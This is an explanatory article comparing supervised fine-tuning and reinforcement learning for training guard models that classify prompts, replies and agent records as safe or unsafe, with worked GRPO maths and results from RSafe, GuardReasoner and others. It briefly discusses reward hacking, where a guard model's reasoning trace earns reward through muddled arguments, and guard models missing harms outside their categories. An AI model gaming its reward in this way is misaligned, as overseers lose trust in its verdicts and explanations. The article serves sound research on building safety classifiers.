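# Reinforcement Learning and Supervised Fine-Tuning for Safety Judgment Models

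## What safety judgment models are and how the two methods train them

A safety judgment model, or guard model, labels text as acceptable or unacceptable under a written policy. The text may be a user's prompt, an assistant's reply, or a record of an AI agent's actions. Companies run guard models alongside their chatbots because a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails to do so, and a separate check can block the request or the reply. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard are among the best known.

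Developers train these models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they adjust the model to reproduce the labels on a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program checks each one against the known label, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. Both methods can start from the same base model and labelled examples, but it has been hard to find out which works better, largely because developers who move to reinforcement learning usually also have their guard model write out its reasoning before it answers.

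### The moderation task

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as two checks. The guard model first checks the user's prompt against a set of policies, and the system blocks the prompt or passes it to the assistant. The guard model then checks the assistant's reply together with the prompt, and the system blocks or delivers the reply. Each check produces a verdict of safe or unsafe. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) added a label for whether the assistant refused.

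One of Zheng and colleagues' cases comes from AegisSafetyTest, a public test set. A user asks how to move into an abandoned lodge in a ski resort safely and "without anyone noticing", to avoid paying rent. The dataset labels this as criminal planning, but ShieldGemma-9B classified it as safe. Zheng and colleagues attribute the miss to the model's training, which covered dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but not squatting. Their own policy has eighteen categories, including one for non-violent crime and fraud that a guard model could match to the request.

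The verdict therefore depends on the policy as much as on the text. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) give the example of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. No standard list of unsafe content includes this harm. Operators can give the *DynaGuard* model any rules they write, even a limit of three sentences per reply. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that also label content under a policy supplied at the time of use.

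Given the ski-lodge prompt, a direct classifier outputs only a verdict. It may be a language model that emits the word "unsafe", or a smaller encoder network that turns the whole text into one vector and predicts the label from it. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) uses an encoder for its guard model, LeanGuard. A reasoning moderator first writes a passage, called a reasoning trace, and then gives its verdict. It might write that the lodge has an owner, that moving in without permission is trespass, and that the user hopes to escape detection. A human reviewer can read and dispute the trace, but it may not reflect what actually produced the verdict.

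The reasoning takes time. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that can judge with or without reasoning. On four A100 GPUs, it averaged 2.6 seconds and 116 tokens (word fragments) per example with reasoning off, compared with 11.6 seconds and 1,069 tokens with reasoning on. In an intermediate setting, where the model chose which policies to reason about, it took 7.5 seconds.

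### Supervised fine-tuning, with and without reasoning

Write S for the policy, x for the text under review and y for its true label. Label-only SFT minimises

L(label-only) = −log P(y | S, x),

averaged over the training set, where P is the probability the model assigns. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 on the ski-lodge prompt, the loss is 0.51; at 0.95 it is 0.05. Training nudges the model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the figure.

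Reasoning SFT asks the model to reproduce a trace r and then the label:

L(reasoning) = −log P(r, y | S, x) = −log P(r | S, x) − log P(y | S, x, r).

The right-hand side splits the loss into one part for the wording of the trace and another for the verdict given that trace. Language models write one token at a time, so the trace part is a sum over every token in the trace. If the trace has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, 200 of the 201 terms measure how well the model reproduces someone else's wording. The verdict is often easy to predict, since the trace usually reveals the conclusion first.

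Developers can mix the two losses. Hoover and colleagues included traces for one third of their training samples and used only labels for the rest. Whoever runs the finished model chooses the mode by inserting an opening tag for either reasoning or an answer. Na kept the losses separate to isolate the effect of reasoning, which few other designs do. He used GuardReasoner's public training set of about 127,000 examples, each with a label and a trace. He trained the same base model once on traces and labels and once on labels alone, with the same optimiser and schedule. In both runs, the loss covered only the target output, not the prompt.

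The traces can come from people or from a stronger model, but guard developers have mostly used a stronger model because moderation datasets typically record annotators' decisions but not their reasons. For GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt, the reply and the correct labels and asked it to fill in the steps between, which produced about 460,000 reasoning steps. Its successor, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used the same approach with newer models. A large Qwen model wrote most of the traces given the correct labels, and a second Qwen model handled samples that the first rejected because of its safety policy. The traces then went through three rounds of automated auditing.

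A trace written this way justifies an answer the writer already had. A model trained on it must produce the same kind of text before it has an answer, and the SFT loss doesn't measure whether the reasoning would have led to the answer if the writer hadn't already known it.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using inputs, labels and an automatic check, without written traces. For a guard model, the check can be as simple as comparing two words. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the company originally trained its internal moderation tool in a similar way, using reinforcement fine-tuning on policy labelling with a reward for matching correct human judgments.

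A training step begins with sampling. The model receives the policy, the ski-lodge prompt and an instruction to reason inside a marked section before giving a verdict. Because sampling is random, repeated attempts, called rollouts, differ, and some may end in "safe" and others in "unsafe". Zheng and colleagues sampled four rollouts per input.

Next a program scores every rollout. In RSafe it first checks the format, meaning that the reasoning and the verdict appear where they should, and then the label. The reward is

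R = α · format + (1 − α) · accuracy,

where both terms are 0 or 1 and accuracy counts as 0 whenever the format fails. A well-formed correct answer scores 1, a well-formed wrong answer scores α, and a malformed one scores 0. Other projects bend the recipe. Zhu and colleagues gave half a point for the verdict on the prompt and half for the verdict on the reply, then deducted something for excess length, but only when both verdicts were right. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) replaced the mechanical check with a language model that compares the output, label and explanation together, with a reference answer. That stretches the word "verifiable", since the checker can itself be wrong.

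The scores then have to become instructions for changing the model. Most recent guard projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematical problems. Older methods such as PPO train a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group as its yardstick. For rollout i, with group mean μ and group standard deviation σ, the advantage is

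Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Suppose the model produces eight well-formed rollouts for the ski-lodge prompt, and six give the correct label, "unsafe". If the reward depends only on the label, the rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a population standard deviation of √(6 × 2) / 8 = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. The eight advantages sum to zero because each is measured from the mean.

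These figures depend on the implementation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate varies with the convention for computing the standard deviation. The sample formula, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +0.54 and −1.62 for the same group. Zheng and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which would give advantages of +0.25 and −0.75. Under standard GRPO, adding a format reward doesn't change the advantages if all eight rollouts are well-formed. The wrong ones then score α instead of 0, which shrinks the gap between right and wrong scores and the standard deviation by the same factor.

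The last step is the update. Every token in a rollout, trace and verdict alike, receives that rollout's advantage. For each token the algorithm computes w, the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote it, and maximises

min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL.

The clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. The KL term penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) set β to zero in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, and got better results on their moderation tasks.

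Training doesn't grade the reasoning trace, so a rollout that reaches "unsafe" through a muddled argument gets the same +0.58 as one with a sound argument. This makes reward hacking possible, where training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to encourage.

### Why unanimous groups contribute nothing

If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward is 1, the mean is 1 and every Rᵢ − μ is zero. These differences are also zero when all eight are wrong. Implementations add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero, so the advantages are zero too. Apart from any effect of the KL term, the model learns nothing from that input.

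Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general version. With right-or-wrong rewards, k correct rollouts out of G, and clipping and the KL term set aside, the update for one input is

g = σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here s₊ is the average direction in which the parameters must move to make the correct rollouts more likely, and s₋ is the same for the wrong ones. So the spread of the rewards, a scaling factor in the advantage formula, sets the strength of the whole update.

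| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Standard deviation σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one of eight answers is wrong, that answer gets a large negative advantage, but the group as a whole changes the model less than a group with four right and four wrong answers would.

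Silent groups are common. If the model is right with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight rollouts, that is about 10% when p is 0.75 and 66% when p is 0.95. Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems. The rate may well be higher for guard models, because after SFT they already answer many inputs correctly almost every time. To address this, Zhu and colleagues sampled several outputs per input from their SFT model before reinforcement learning and kept only the inputs that produced both right and wrong outputs.

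### How the two methods differ

Shao and colleagues showed that SFT and GRPO updates share a common form: a sum of terms, each a coefficient multiplied by the direction that would make some output more likely. In SFT, the output comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1, so each term can only make its output more likely. In GRPO, the output comes from the current model and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative and push the model away from something it has just written.

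For a guard model that gives only a verdict, this difference nearly disappears. SFT raises log P(y), the log-probability of the right label, while reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, which with no trace is just P(y). On any single input the two gradients point the same way, because the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P. The methods differ only in how they weight inputs, with SFT giving more weight to those the model gets badly wrong. Reinforcement learning can do far more when there is a trace, because many different traces can precede the same label and some lead to the right one more reliably. This is a good reason to introduce reinforcement learning and traces together, but doing so makes their effects hard to tell apart.

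Most projects train in two stages, with SFT first to give the model a stable format before reinforcement learning. Hoover and colleagues ran SFT on 80,000 samples and then GRPO on 11,000. Zheng and colleagues skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to an instruction-tuned model, using about 10,000 examples. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested GRPO on top of SFT but released a model trained by SFT alone, for speed and simplicity.

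Some early reasoning moderators were trained without GRPO or any other online method. After reasoning SFT, Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs. They sampled several outputs per input from the SFT model and, when some were correct and others incorrect, paired one of each. They gave more weight in the loss to inputs with more incorrect outputs. The DPO loss widens the gap between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect outputs, measured relative to a frozen reference model. Because the pairs stay fixed while the model changes, they don't include mistakes the model starts making during training. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of updating the samples in mathematics, using a simpler method that fine-tunes on correct outputs. Samples from the original SFT model and the current model worked about equally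 well at first, but the current model's samples worked clearly better as training went on. Later GuardReasoner models were trained with GRPO.

### How researchers score a guard model

Take 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and a guard model with these results:

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful: 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard model caught, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flagged, 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Plain accuracy looks flattering at 94%, but a guard model that passed everything would score 90%. Most guard papers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with harmful as the positive class:

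F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.

All of these figures describe the guard model at a single threshold. The model usually gives each message a score, the probability it assigns to "unsafe", and the system flags messages that score above the threshold the operator has chosen. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies across its full range, and the area under it summarises how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones. A perfect ranking gives an area of 1, and random scores would give about 0.10 here, the share of harmful messages in the set.

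An operator who handles millions of messages a day cares more about the strict end of the curve than about the whole curve. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of harmful messages the guard model catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones, nine out of 900 in this case. If it catches 55 of the 100 harmful ones at that threshold, recall is 55%. Na uses a measure of this kind. Liu and colleagues at Meta instead report recall at 90% precision, which requires at least nine in ten flagged messages to be violations. With 55 catches and nine false alarms, precision is only 86%, so the threshold would have to rise further, perhaps to 45 catches and five false alarms, for a recall of 45%. Both measures depend on fine differences between high scores. Neither measures calibration, which is how closely the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

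The mix of traffic also affects the two strict measures differently. Suppose the guard model in the table, at its original threshold, classified 1,000 messages, ten of them harmful. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would catch eight of the ten and raise 44 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 67% to 15%.

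## Three views on which method is better

Guard model developers fall into roughly three camps. One uses reinforcement learning with little or no SFT beforehand. Another trains directly on the labels and sees no need for anything more elaborate. The largest runs SFT first, then reinforcement learning. All three mix claims about the training method with claims about reasoning before the verdict, which need separate answers.

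### Reinforcement learning from the start

Liu and colleagues at Meta argue that moderation policies are hard to learn from labelled examples alone, because the policies have levels of severity, exception clauses, and distinctions that depend on subtle wording or an earlier message in the conversation. A model that only reproduces labels can learn its annotators' quirks instead of the policy, and then fail on ambiguous or adversarial posts. The team compares moderation to programming and mathematics, where a model also has to work through rules, but concedes that nothing can check the steps of a moderation argument the way a compiler can check code.

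They also say that good labels are slow and expensive to collect. At Meta, policy writers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Training expert reviewers then takes a couple of months, after which the reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels need several rounds of correction, and each round adds weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. The team claims that reinforcement learning can work with only a few hundred.

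Their third argument is against doing too much SFT before reinforcement learning, which can only reward what the model produces. If SFT on tens of thousands of examples has taught the model one way of answering, its rollouts will look alike and may never include better lines of reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues, who built RSafe, worry more about harms that nobody labelled. For example, if a user asks how to download Netflix shows without paying, a guard model passes the request as safe if copyright was not among its training categories. They want a model that can analyse a case under whatever policy it receives, "instead of memorizing every conceivable misuse scenario", so they skip SFT and let the model work out its own reasoning.

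Much of this is an argument for reasoning, and a model could learn to reason about a copyright policy without reinforcement learning, from written traces or simply a good prompt. Reinforcement learning adds a different source of traces. GPT-4o was given the labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's traces, whereas RSafe writes its own without access to the labels.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

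The best-known general evidence for this view comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

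Reinforcement learning and further SFT started from the same checkpoint and used equal amounts of computation. These are the results under the changed rules, for the text-only versions of the tasks:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, share solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, share of steps correct | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

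The experiment is relevant to moderation because an operator who writes a new policy also changes the rules after training, but several details weaken the analogy. Reinforcement learning came after SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model in the card game, every run failed because the model rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the new rules when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

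The model could also revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Reinforcement learning improved card-game results under the new rules by 5.99 percentage points when the model had ten attempts, but by 0.48 points when it had one, which is what a guard model normally gets.

Later work has mostly attributed SFT's weaker generalization to its training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the problem to training on a single fixed instruction template, which lets the model ignore what the instruction means. With varied instructions and written reasoning added to the data, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines on tasks that included arithmetic and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better in vision-language models, but it also looks for the cause in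 the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. That comparison was uneven because reinforcement learning used eight rollouts per problem. SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning when they gave it as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It matched reinforcement learning when they equalized the total number of rollouts, about 138,000. It then outperformed reinforcement learning with a mixture of 90% solutions from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

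So SFT can generalise, but the best recipe here used data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the recipe also transfers badly to moderation, which none of these papers tested. Most of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, and Hou and colleagues suggest they helped because they still contained correct intermediate steps. A guard model's incorrect rollout ends in the opposite verdict, so imitating it would mean training on a wrong label.

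### Direct supervision

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) make the plainest case against reinforcement learning in *Narrow Decision Models*. They work at Softplan, a Brazilian software company, on a model that routes court documents to the right unit of a public legal office. They write that reinforcement learning makes sense when the developer sees only the result of the action taken. For example, the developer may learn that a document went to the wrong unit without learning which unit was right. When the developer already has the right answer, a supervised loss can use it directly, without the noise of sampling. This applies even more clearly to a guard model with two labels, because a developer who knows that "safe" was wrong also knows that "unsafe" was right.

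Their model is an encoder that outputs probabilities rather than text. They chose this design partly because an encoder costs several times less per token to train than a text-generating model of comparable quality. They also want scores an operator can use, and they expect that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise would make a model overconfident.

Their training data is also relevant to RSafe's criticism about memorised categories. They plan to train on invented organisation charts and replace 30% of the option names with meaningless codes, so that the model has to read the descriptions to choose correctly. A guard developer could do something similar by including messages that are acceptable under one policy and a violation under another. A supervised model couldn't get both cases right by memorising the message.

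*Reasoning's Razor*, by Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025), makes a related argument about the drawbacks of reasoning before a verdict, not about reinforcement learning itself. It starts from the point that a classifier that flags 10% of harmless queries would obstruct millions of users, so a usable one must often keep false alarms below 1%. That requires scores that distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones. A model that reasons first tends to settle on an answer before it gives the verdict, so it is nearly certain even when it is wrong. At strict thresholds, the researchers therefore prefer the probability from a direct verdict, or a combination of scores produced with and without reasoning.

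They compare reasoning with not reasoning at the time of use. They trained their safety model, a Llama-3-8B, with SFT on GuardReasoner's data. Their objection would apply equally to any reasoning moderator with such polarised scores, however it was trained, but not to a reinforcement-trained model that answered without reasoning.

### SFT first, then reinforcement learning

In the two-stage view, each method has a separate job. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) first train *GuardReasoner-VL*, a guard model for text and images, with SFT on 123,000 examples with reasoning traces from GPT-4o, which gives it a basic ability to reason about moderation. They believe that training on fixed data alone limits performance, so they then use reinforcement learning on harder examples. To select these, they run the SFT model four times on every example and keep those it gets wrong every time. They also join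 pairs of examples and label the result harmful if either example was harmful, which teaches the model to find a harmful passage in mostly harmless content. To encourage exploration, they let each update change the model more at the beginning of reinforcement learning than at the end.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues at Capital One divide their AdaGuard data similarly, using easier examples for SFT and harder ones for GRPO, though the two pools differ less than this suggests. The target share of difficult cases was 14% for SFT and 16% for GRPO, and the average number of policies per input was 5.1 for SFT and 6.3 for GRPO.

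AdaGuard's reward is a stronger argument for the second stage. When AdaGuard chooses to reason about a policy, the training program also samples a verdict from it without reasoning. The reward is 1.5 if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and -1.25 if it did the reverse. If both verdicts were right, the reward is 1.0 on a difficult case and 0.8 on an easy one. SFT on fixed examples has no direct equivalent, because the examples don't record what the current model would have answered without reasoning.

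A different model, also called AdaGuard, judges records of AI agents' actions against policies of up to 100 rules. In *AdaGuard: An Adaptive Guard Model with User-defined Policies*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) use SFT to train their model to produce an analysis and a list of broken rules from a policy and a record. Some training pairs keep the record and change the policy, or the reverse, so SFT already trains the model to use both.

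Reinforcement learning then grades the whole list. Suppose an agent broke rules 2 and 5. Naming both in order gets a reward of 1, naming only rule 2 gets 0.33, and naming only rule 7 gets −0.5. Standard SFT scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, so it never grades a complete list that the model wrote. The reward doesn't depend on whether the accompanying analysis is true.

Hoover and colleagues train DynaGuard in the same order but say little to justify it, except that SFT enables the model to answer with or without reasoning.

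This camp and Meta's team disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues at Meta say that reinforcement learning after a moderate amount of SFT corrects the remaining errors and sharpens the boundary between labels. They object to very large SFT runs, and the two-stage projects could accept that objection and still do SFT before reinforcement learning.

### Why a classifier that doesn't reason gains little

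When a model outputs only a verdict, SFT and reinforcement learning differ only in how hard they push on each input. Let p be the probability of the right label, and let z be its logit, the raw score behind that probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so dp/dz = p(1 − p).

SFT maximises log p. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, so the gradient on the logit is

(1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

Under a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is p itself, so its gradient is p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). That leaves

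p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)).

Davis and Recht (2025) reach the same result from the other direction in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showing that GRPO maximises 2 · arcsin(√p) in this idealised case. RSafe's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so p(1 − p) describes it better.

| Probability of the right label | SFT | Expected reward | GRPO, large groups |
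|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.22 |

When the model gives the correct answer a probability of only p = 0.05, the SFT gradient is twenty times as large as the gradient for plain expected reward and more than four times as large as the one for GRPO. Both forms of reinforcement learning have equally large gradients at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, so they update the model as strongly when it is almost certain to be right as when it is almost certain to be wrong.

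*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes standard reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood, the objective behind SFT. The logarithm expands as

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The first term is p − 1, which is the expected reward minus a constant. The other terms hardly matter when p is close to 1, but they make up most of the gradient when p is 0.05.

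Those figures are also averages over many samples. At p = 0.05, all eight rollouts are wrong in about two-thirds of groups, and those groups contribute nothing to the gradient. SFT computes its exact gradient in a single pass through the model.

Reinforcement learning penalizes confident mistakes less heavily than supervised fine-tuning does. This could be an advantage if some labels are wrong, because a mislabelled example often looks like a confident mistake. But a developer can get the same protection without sampling. Antunes and colleagues, for example, add a bounded term to their supervised loss so that a few bad labels can't dominate training.

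Davis and Recht caution against overstating the importance of the choice of objective. A sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under all three objectives, with every training answer correct. They compare the choice to one between two standard classification losses, where the better option depends on the task. For a direct classifier, the main argument against reinforcement learning is therefore that it adds computation and noise by using samples to estimate something the developer can calculate.

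### What changes when a trace comes first

With a reasoning moderator, that calculation becomes impossible. The trace r comes between the input and the verdict, and the dataset contains only the label. The probability of the right label is now a sum over every trace the model might write:

P(y | S, x) = Σᵣ P(r | S, x) · P(y | S, x, r).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible traces of 200 tokens, which is too many to sum over. A developer who has only labels must therefore sample traces, whichever objective they use. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) does this with a supervised objective. It treats the reasoning as an unobserved variable, maximises the likelihood of the known answer, and averages the gradient over sampled traces that reach it. In practice, this is much like reinforcement learning.

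Reasoning SFT avoids the sum over reasoning traces by training on one trace chosen in advance. It raises the joint probability of that trace and the label, which is only one term in the sum. SFT provides no way to discover whether another trace would lead the model to the right verdict more reliably.

Return to the ski-lodge prompt, whose right label is "unsafe", and suppose the model writes only two kinds of trace. In 10% of rollouts it asks who owns the lodge, and then answers "unsafe" 95% of the time. In the other 90% it treats the prompt as a question about winter safety, and answers "unsafe" 20% of the time. Overall it is right with probability

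0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.275.

If training made the ownership trace appear in 90% of rollouts, the figure would rise to 0.875, even if the model drew its verdict from each kind of trace exactly as before. GRPO favors this shift because ownership traces earn above-average rewards. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.275 × 0.725) = 0.447, so an ownership trace has an average advantage of (0.95 − 0.275) / 0.447 = +1.51, and a winter-safety trace has −0.17. A classifier that produces no traces cannot improve by shifting from one kind of trace to another.

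A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) covers the general case. If a share c of traces is sound, and sound and unsound traces lead to the right answer with probabilities a and b, the expected advantage of a sound trace in a large group is

(1 − c)(a − b) / σ.

How strongly a label-only reward favors better reasoning depends on the gap between a and b. In mathematics the gap is usually wide, because faulty working seldom produces the right number. A guard model chooses between only two labels, so faulty reasoning can easily produce the right one. Suppose the winter-safety trace ended in "unsafe" 90% of the time, perhaps because the model tends to label any mention of acting unnoticed as unsafe. The ownership trace's average advantage would fall from 1.51 to 0.15. Training would then do little to favor the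 better argument, although the model would be right 90.5% of the time. Results from mathematics may therefore overstate how much a label-only reward can improve a guard model's reasoning.

Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model can already do. Davis and Recht point out that it cannot make progress if neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer. This limit is less obvious for a guard model, which can often guess the right label without ever writing a sound trace. This is the best argument for starting with SFT, because written traces can teach the model useful lines of reasoning, and reinforcement learning can then make the successful ones more common.

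The choice of examples for the second stage also matters. GuardReasoner-VL keeps those that its SFT model failed four times out of four. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, these examples would often produce groups with no correct rollout and therefore no gradient. GuardReasoner-VL's reward also depends on length. A completely wrong rollout scores −16 if its trace is a quarter of the maximum length and −4 if it is half, provided the cut-off for the length bonus is no lower than half. A group of wrong answers therefore still provides a gradient, but it only trains the model to write more.

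### Where the views part

The camps expect different results from the same experiments. The direct camp expects reinforcement learning to add little accuracy once SFT has made good use of the labels. The other two expect a gain, especially when applying a policy takes several steps. Meta's team also expects a few hundred labels to be enough to produce that gain. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that part of any gain could come from giving reinforcement learning more traces to learn from.

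The camps also disagree about how much a model can learn from rewards for a correct final label, and the reinforcement learning camp is itself divided. Zheng and colleagues rely on these rewards to guide the reasoning, while Liu and colleagues at Meta found them open to reward hacking and added others. The direct camp predicts that right-or-wrong rewards and reasoning traces will both harm calibration, making scores unreliable at the strict thresholds where operators need them.

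RSafe predicts that a model that analyses each case will withstand new jailbreaks and unfamiliar policies better than one trained on labels. Supporters of direct classification can answer that including varied policies in the training data would achieve the same result. The three views differ most on explanations. A direct classifier gives none, a model trained on GPT-4o's traces learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, and a model trained by reinforcement learning writes its own, which may not be the reasons for its verdict.

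## Accuracy before and after reinforcement learning

To measure what reinforcement learning does for accuracy, a developer would train four copies of one base model on the same labelled examples. Two copies would learn by SFT, one from labels alone and one from written traces followed by labels. Two would learn by reinforcement learning, one answering directly and one reasoning first. Suppose they reached these F1 scores, which are invented:

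| | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70 | 76 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 80 |

Here reinforcement learning adds one point to a model that answers directly and four points to a model that reasons. A researcher who trained only the copies scoring 70 and 80 would see a ten-point gain and might credit all of it to reinforcement learning, although six of those points came from written traces alone.

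If a developer runs SFT and then reinforcement learning, the finished model has had more training than the SFT checkpoint, often on examples chosen for their difficulty. A fair comparison would continue SFT from that checkpoint with the same examples and the same amount of extra computation. Chu and colleagues did this in their card-game and navigation experiments.

Seven guard projects have published parts of this comparison: RSafe, DynaGuard, GuardReasoner-VL, GuardReasoner-Omni, the AdaGuard that judges agents' actions, BLM-Guard and ProGuard. In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trained a model to check video advertisements against the platform's rules. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for text and images without any SFT.

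| Project | Label-only SFT | Reasoning SFT | RL without reasoning | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSafe | no | no | unclear | yes, no SFT first |
| DynaGuard | yes | no | no | yes, after SFT |
| BLM-Guard | roughly | yes | no | yes, after SFT |
| GuardReasoner-VL | yes | yes | no | yes, after SFT |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | no | yes | no | yes, after SFT |
| AdaGuard (agents) | no | yes | no | yes, after SFT |
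| ProGuard | no | no | no | yes, with and without SFT first |

None of the seven has all four copies, and none reports the control with extra SFT.

### Reinforcement learning without SFT

Zheng and colleagues trained RSafe from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, and drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples from each of their sources. They scored the result on six public test sets, three of user prompts and three of assistants' replies, alongside two reduced versions of the system. These are the F1 scores:

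| Test set | Without RL | Without reasoning | Full RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| AegisSafetyTest (prompts) | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
| XSTest (replies) | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 |
| Unweighted average | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.818 |

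Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reinforcement learning are both indispensable, but they don't define the two versions of RSafe that each lack one of them. RSafe has no SFT stage, so the version without reinforcement learning is almost certainly the original Qwen model prompted with RSafe's instructions. The version without reasoning is harder to identify. It could be a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer directly, which would belong in the emptiest column of the table of projects, or it could be the finished RSafe told to skip the reasoning.

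On three of the six test sets, the version without reasoning scored within one point of the version without reinforcement learning. If it really was trained on 10,000 labelled examples, the training helped little on those sets. One possible explanation is that a model that answers in one word tends to give the same answer each time when asked the same question. If it gives its preferred answer 95% of the time, 81% of RSafe's four-rollout groups are unanimous and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

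The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody trained the same Qwen model on the same 10,000 examples with SFT. RSafe's 12-point average gain over the prompted model therefore includes any improvement that other training on those labels would also have produced. Much of that improvement could come from learning patterns specific to particular datasets. The listed training sources include the training splits of ToxicChat, Aegis, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and RSafe gained 3.0 to 11.5 points on those four test sets. On OpenAI Moderation, which is not a listed source, it gained 0.6 points and scored lower than the version without reasoning.

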